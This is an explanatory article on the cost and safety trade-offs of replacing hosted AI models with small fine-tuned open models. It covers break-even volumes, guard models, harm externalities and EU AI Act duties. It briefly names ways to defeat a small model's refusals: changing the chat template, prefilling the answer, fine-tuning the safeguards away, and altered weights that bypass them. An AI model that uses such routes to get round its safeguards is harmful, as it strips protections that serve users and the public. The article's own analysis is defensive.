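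Ergo is a large model, with 1.1 trillion parameters. Its most compact official version is a 626-gigabyte download and needs at least four or eight of Nvidia's newest data-center cards, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), an article from a German site. Gupta's *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* reports that a suitable server costs $400,000 to $500,000 and that, in one test on rented hardware, running Ergo privately cost about twice the Bedrock price. Another company rented four Nvidia H200 cards to run a DeepSeek model for $13,200 a month, which was double its bill for Claude and more than DeepSeek itself would have charged, according to Downing's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* (2026). Rented cards cost the same whether or not they are in use, so private hosting suits steady, heavy traffic.

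A student model with 7 or 8 billion parameters fits on one GPU. At the rate in Downing's example, one GPU costs $3,300 a month, or $39,600 a year.

### What safety adds to the bill

The sources for these prices don't give a cost for safety work. I assumed the amounts below for a company that fine-tunes a small model four times a year, so each company will need to substitute its own.

The tests cost very little to run. A run of 1,200 prompts, with Opus as the judge, costs about $10 if each verdict takes 1,500 input tokens and 100 output tokens. Most of the expense is people's time. Four fine-tunings a year, with one run before and one after each, require eight runs. Reading just under 200 verdicts from each run, at two minutes per verdict, takes about 50 hours a year.

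| Yearly safety cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Reading test results | 50 hours at $100 | $5,000 |
| Choosing and checking safety data | 50 hours at $100 | $5,000 |
| Monitoring, updates and incident response | A quarter of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year | $50,000 |
| Total | | $60,000 |

A guard model adds a cost to every request because it has to read both the user's message and the model's answer. Good guard models are free to download. The Next Web describes one, Mistral's Shieldstral, which checks text and images against rules written in plain language and, Mistral says, matches models seven times its size. Running a guard model still takes computing power. If the student and the guard each cost $0.10 per million tokens (another assumption), a 2,000-token request costs $0.0002 to answer and $0.0002 to screen. A guard as large as the student doubles the cost of a request,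 but the $0.0004 total is still less than half of Luna's price.

The guard's mistakes can cost more than running it. If it wrongly blocks 1% of 5 million requests a year, 50,000 requests go unanswered. Handling each by phone at $5 would cost $250,000, over four times the safety budget. A hosted model's filter also blocks some acceptable requests, so only the difference in wrongly blocked requests counts toward the cost of replacing it.

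### The break-even volume

Let F be the yearly fixed cost of safety work, c_hosted the cost of a request to the hosted model, and c_small the cost of a request to the small model including the guard. The small model becomes cheaper when the number of requests a year exceeds

V = F/(c_hosted − c_small)

If F is $60,000 and c_small is $0.0004, replacing Sonnet breaks even at 60,000/0.0116 ≈ 5.2 million requests. The table gives the results for all three hosted models, and for Luna at its old price of $1 and $6.

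| Hosted model | Saving per request | Break-even per year | Break-even per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.0156 | 3.8 million | 10,500 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.0116 | 5.2 million | 14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, old price | $0.0041 | 14.6 million | 40,100 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, current price | $0.0005 | 120 million | 329,000 |

The calculation assumes that the small model does the job as well as the hosted one. This is generous to the small model if it replaces Opus, but more reasonable if it replaces Luna, the natural competitor for simple work.

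OpenAI's price cut raised the break-even volume against Luna about eightfold in a single day. For a company that had built its own model for 30 million requests a year, the cut would have turned a $63,000 saving into a $45,000 loss. If the guard cost $0.0007 a request instead of $0.0002, the small model would cost exactly as much per request as Luna, and the company could not recover the cost of the safety work at any volume.

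Discounts for repeated text narrow the gap further. *Amazon Ergo vs. Claude Opus 5.5* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports a price of $0.20 per million tokens for input that Opus has recently processed. If 1,000 of the 1,500 input tokens are standing instructions that qualify for this price, the break-even volume against Opus rises by about a third.

Fixed costs hardly matter at very large volumes. The telephone company AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day and runs about 40% of its AI workload on open models, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). If AT&T's requests were the size assumed here, it would pass even the break-even volume against Luna in less than six days, and it could pay for a safety team and still save money.

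#### Counting the harm

The formula leaves out the expected loss from incidents. For a public service, this loss grows with traffic, so it belongs in the cost per request, not in F.

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the small model with its guard answers such requests unsafely 10 percentage points more often than the hosted model with its filter, it gives one extra unsafe answer per 10,000 requests. At 10 million requests a year, the small model saves $56,000 compared with Sonnet after all safety costs, but gives 1,000 extra unsafe answers. An average of $56 of harm per extra unsafe answer would cancel the saving.

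Most unsafe answers probably cause no harm, because the person asking was only curious or could have found the same text elsewhere. But a few can be very costly, and a single $56,000 settlement would cancel the year's saving. Neither the share of harmful requests nor the average loss is well known, so these are the least certain parts of the calculation. Measuring the difference in unsafe answers for one's own model is much easier, provided the test includes the guard, which the Safety Index leaves out.

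### How the answer changes with the use

A small model is easiest to justify for a closed internal task, such as sorting invoices or labeling support tickets. The users are employees the company can identify, and a program can reject any output that isn't one of the expected labels, so the company might not need the guard or the extra engineer. With F at $10,000, the break-even volume falls to about 850,000 requests a year against Sonnet and 14 million against Luna. A model that refuses nothing is also less of a worry behind a company login than on a public website, which makes Coinbase's choice of GLM for its engineers look more reasonable.

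A public chatbot needs the whole safety budget because strangers will test it and some will publish what they find. A company that controls the website can at least stop users from changing the chat template or writing the start of the model's answer, two of the easiest ways to defeat a small model's refusals. It loses that control once it gives customers the weights, for example inside a phone app.

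For a medical adviser, honesty matters more than refusal. The usual danger is a confident wrong dose in reply to an innocent question, and a guard model that looks for forbidden subjects is unlikely to stop it. Distilled students are a poor choice unless their developer has tested them carefully, since R1's students declined far fewer questions they couldn't answer than comparable chat models did. The price per token hardly matters next to the cost of checking answers. If a clinician who costs $90 an hour spends one minute checking each answer, the check costs $1.50, more than 90 times the price of the Opus request. At that rate, a model whose answers need less correction is cheaper overall at almost any token price.

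An agent with tools can do harm through its actions as well as its words, for example by deleting files or sending private data to the wrong address. Refusal training on plain requests doesn't cover this well, and a guard that reads one message at a time may miss steps that are harmful only in combination. The guard also has more to read. Bien's podcast agent made 22 calls to Ergo for one episode, so a guard on every call would have run 22 times. Limiting what the agent may do and requiring a person's approval for anything irreversible is better protection, but a hosted model needs these measures too. Models can still behave differently within those limits. In Bien's test, Opus asked whether to leave a guest's personal topic out of the summary, while Ergo included it without asking. This is only one run of each model, but pass rates and token prices wouldn't show this kind of difference.

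### Who bears the harm

A company that skips safety work keeps the savings, while much of the harm falls on other people. A business with 2 million requests a year would pay $24,000 for Sonnet, $60,800 for a small model with proper safeguards, or $400 for the same model without any. A careful business of this size should stay with the hosted model, but one willing to skip the safeguards can save $23,600 a year by switching. A customer who follows bad advice, or the victim of a fraud that the chatbot helped to write, bears the loss unless a court or regulator shifts it back to the business.

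The developer of the original model may also decline responsibility. According to KIberblick, Amazon states that it neither designed nor tested Ergo for uses that European law classes as high-risk, so anyone who builds such a product carries the risk alone. For decisions in credit, medicine, employment and law, the license requires human oversight, testing and notices to users. It also forbids deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards, though altered versions that do this were circulating a day after release. The license doesn't address training other models on Ergo's answers, so it sets no conditions on what a model distilled from Ergo should refuse.

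### What the EU AI Act asks of those who modify a model

The European Union's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the market. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and those with the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

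Someone who fine-tunes another company's model can also become a provider, but only if the change is very large. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the usual threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original model, and the new provider's duties cover only the modification. For a given model, training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. Olmo 3 7B trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, so a company would have to train it on about 2 trillion more to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens of customer-service transcripts would use about 1/200,000 of that amount.

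These rules therefore place almost no duty on an ordinary fine-tuner to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests, although fine-tuning on far less data than it would take to reach the threshold can remove much of that behavior. The threshold spares small companies paperwork, which is a reasonable aim, but the computing power used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much a model's safety has changed.

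Other parts of the Act apply to the finished product. A company that builds a chatbot on an open model and offers it under its own name is the provider of that system, whoever trained the model. It must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, a duty that took effect in August. A company that adapts a general model for a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants, takes on the much heavier duties of a high-risk provider, but the EU has postponed those rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on December 2, 2026, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that even models kept in-house and never released to the public may fall under the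 Act.

### The case for each

Privacy may be a stronger argument for small models than cost. A hospital or bank that runs its own model doesn't have to send its records to anyone. It loses this advantage if it rents an open model from a cloud company. KIberblick notes that European customers can use Ergo on Bedrock only if they let Amazon route their requests to data centers anywhere in the world. The most cautious buyers of a model like Ergo therefore face the highest bill, as Gupta observes. A small model lowers that bill because it needs only one rented card. Financial firms especially want to run calculations in-house, according to Semafor, but CTGT's founder describes regulated companies as stuck because nobody senior will approve the Chinese models from which many student models are distilled.

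Owners of open weights also decide when the model changes, so their test results still apply until they modify it. A provider can update or withdraw a hosted model, after which a customer's old test results no longer apply. If fine-tuning weakens an open model's refusals and someone notices, the repair can be cheap.

The main argument for hosted models is that the provider handles filters, monitoring and fixes, which small companies tend to skip. The provider spreads the cost over all its customers, so a business with a few thousand requests a day usually pays it less than the business would spend doing that work properly alone. Hosted models are also still well ahead on the longest tasks, and their customers benefit from price cuts without buying or retraining anything.

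Many companies use both hosted and open models. In *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026), the software founder Dhruv Amin compares using a leading model for every task to "chartering a jet to cross the street", but none of the experts in the article expects businesses to give up such models. 机器之心 reports that Tinder's technology chief, whose projected yearly bill rose from $1 million to $10 million in six months, has begun moving some users' requests to open models. Splitting the traffic makes sense when the easy requests are also safe, but a request for help with a poison can be short and simple. A router that sorts only by difficulty would send it to the cheaper model, which has weaker refusals. The guard model therefore has to screen requests before the router sends them anywhere.
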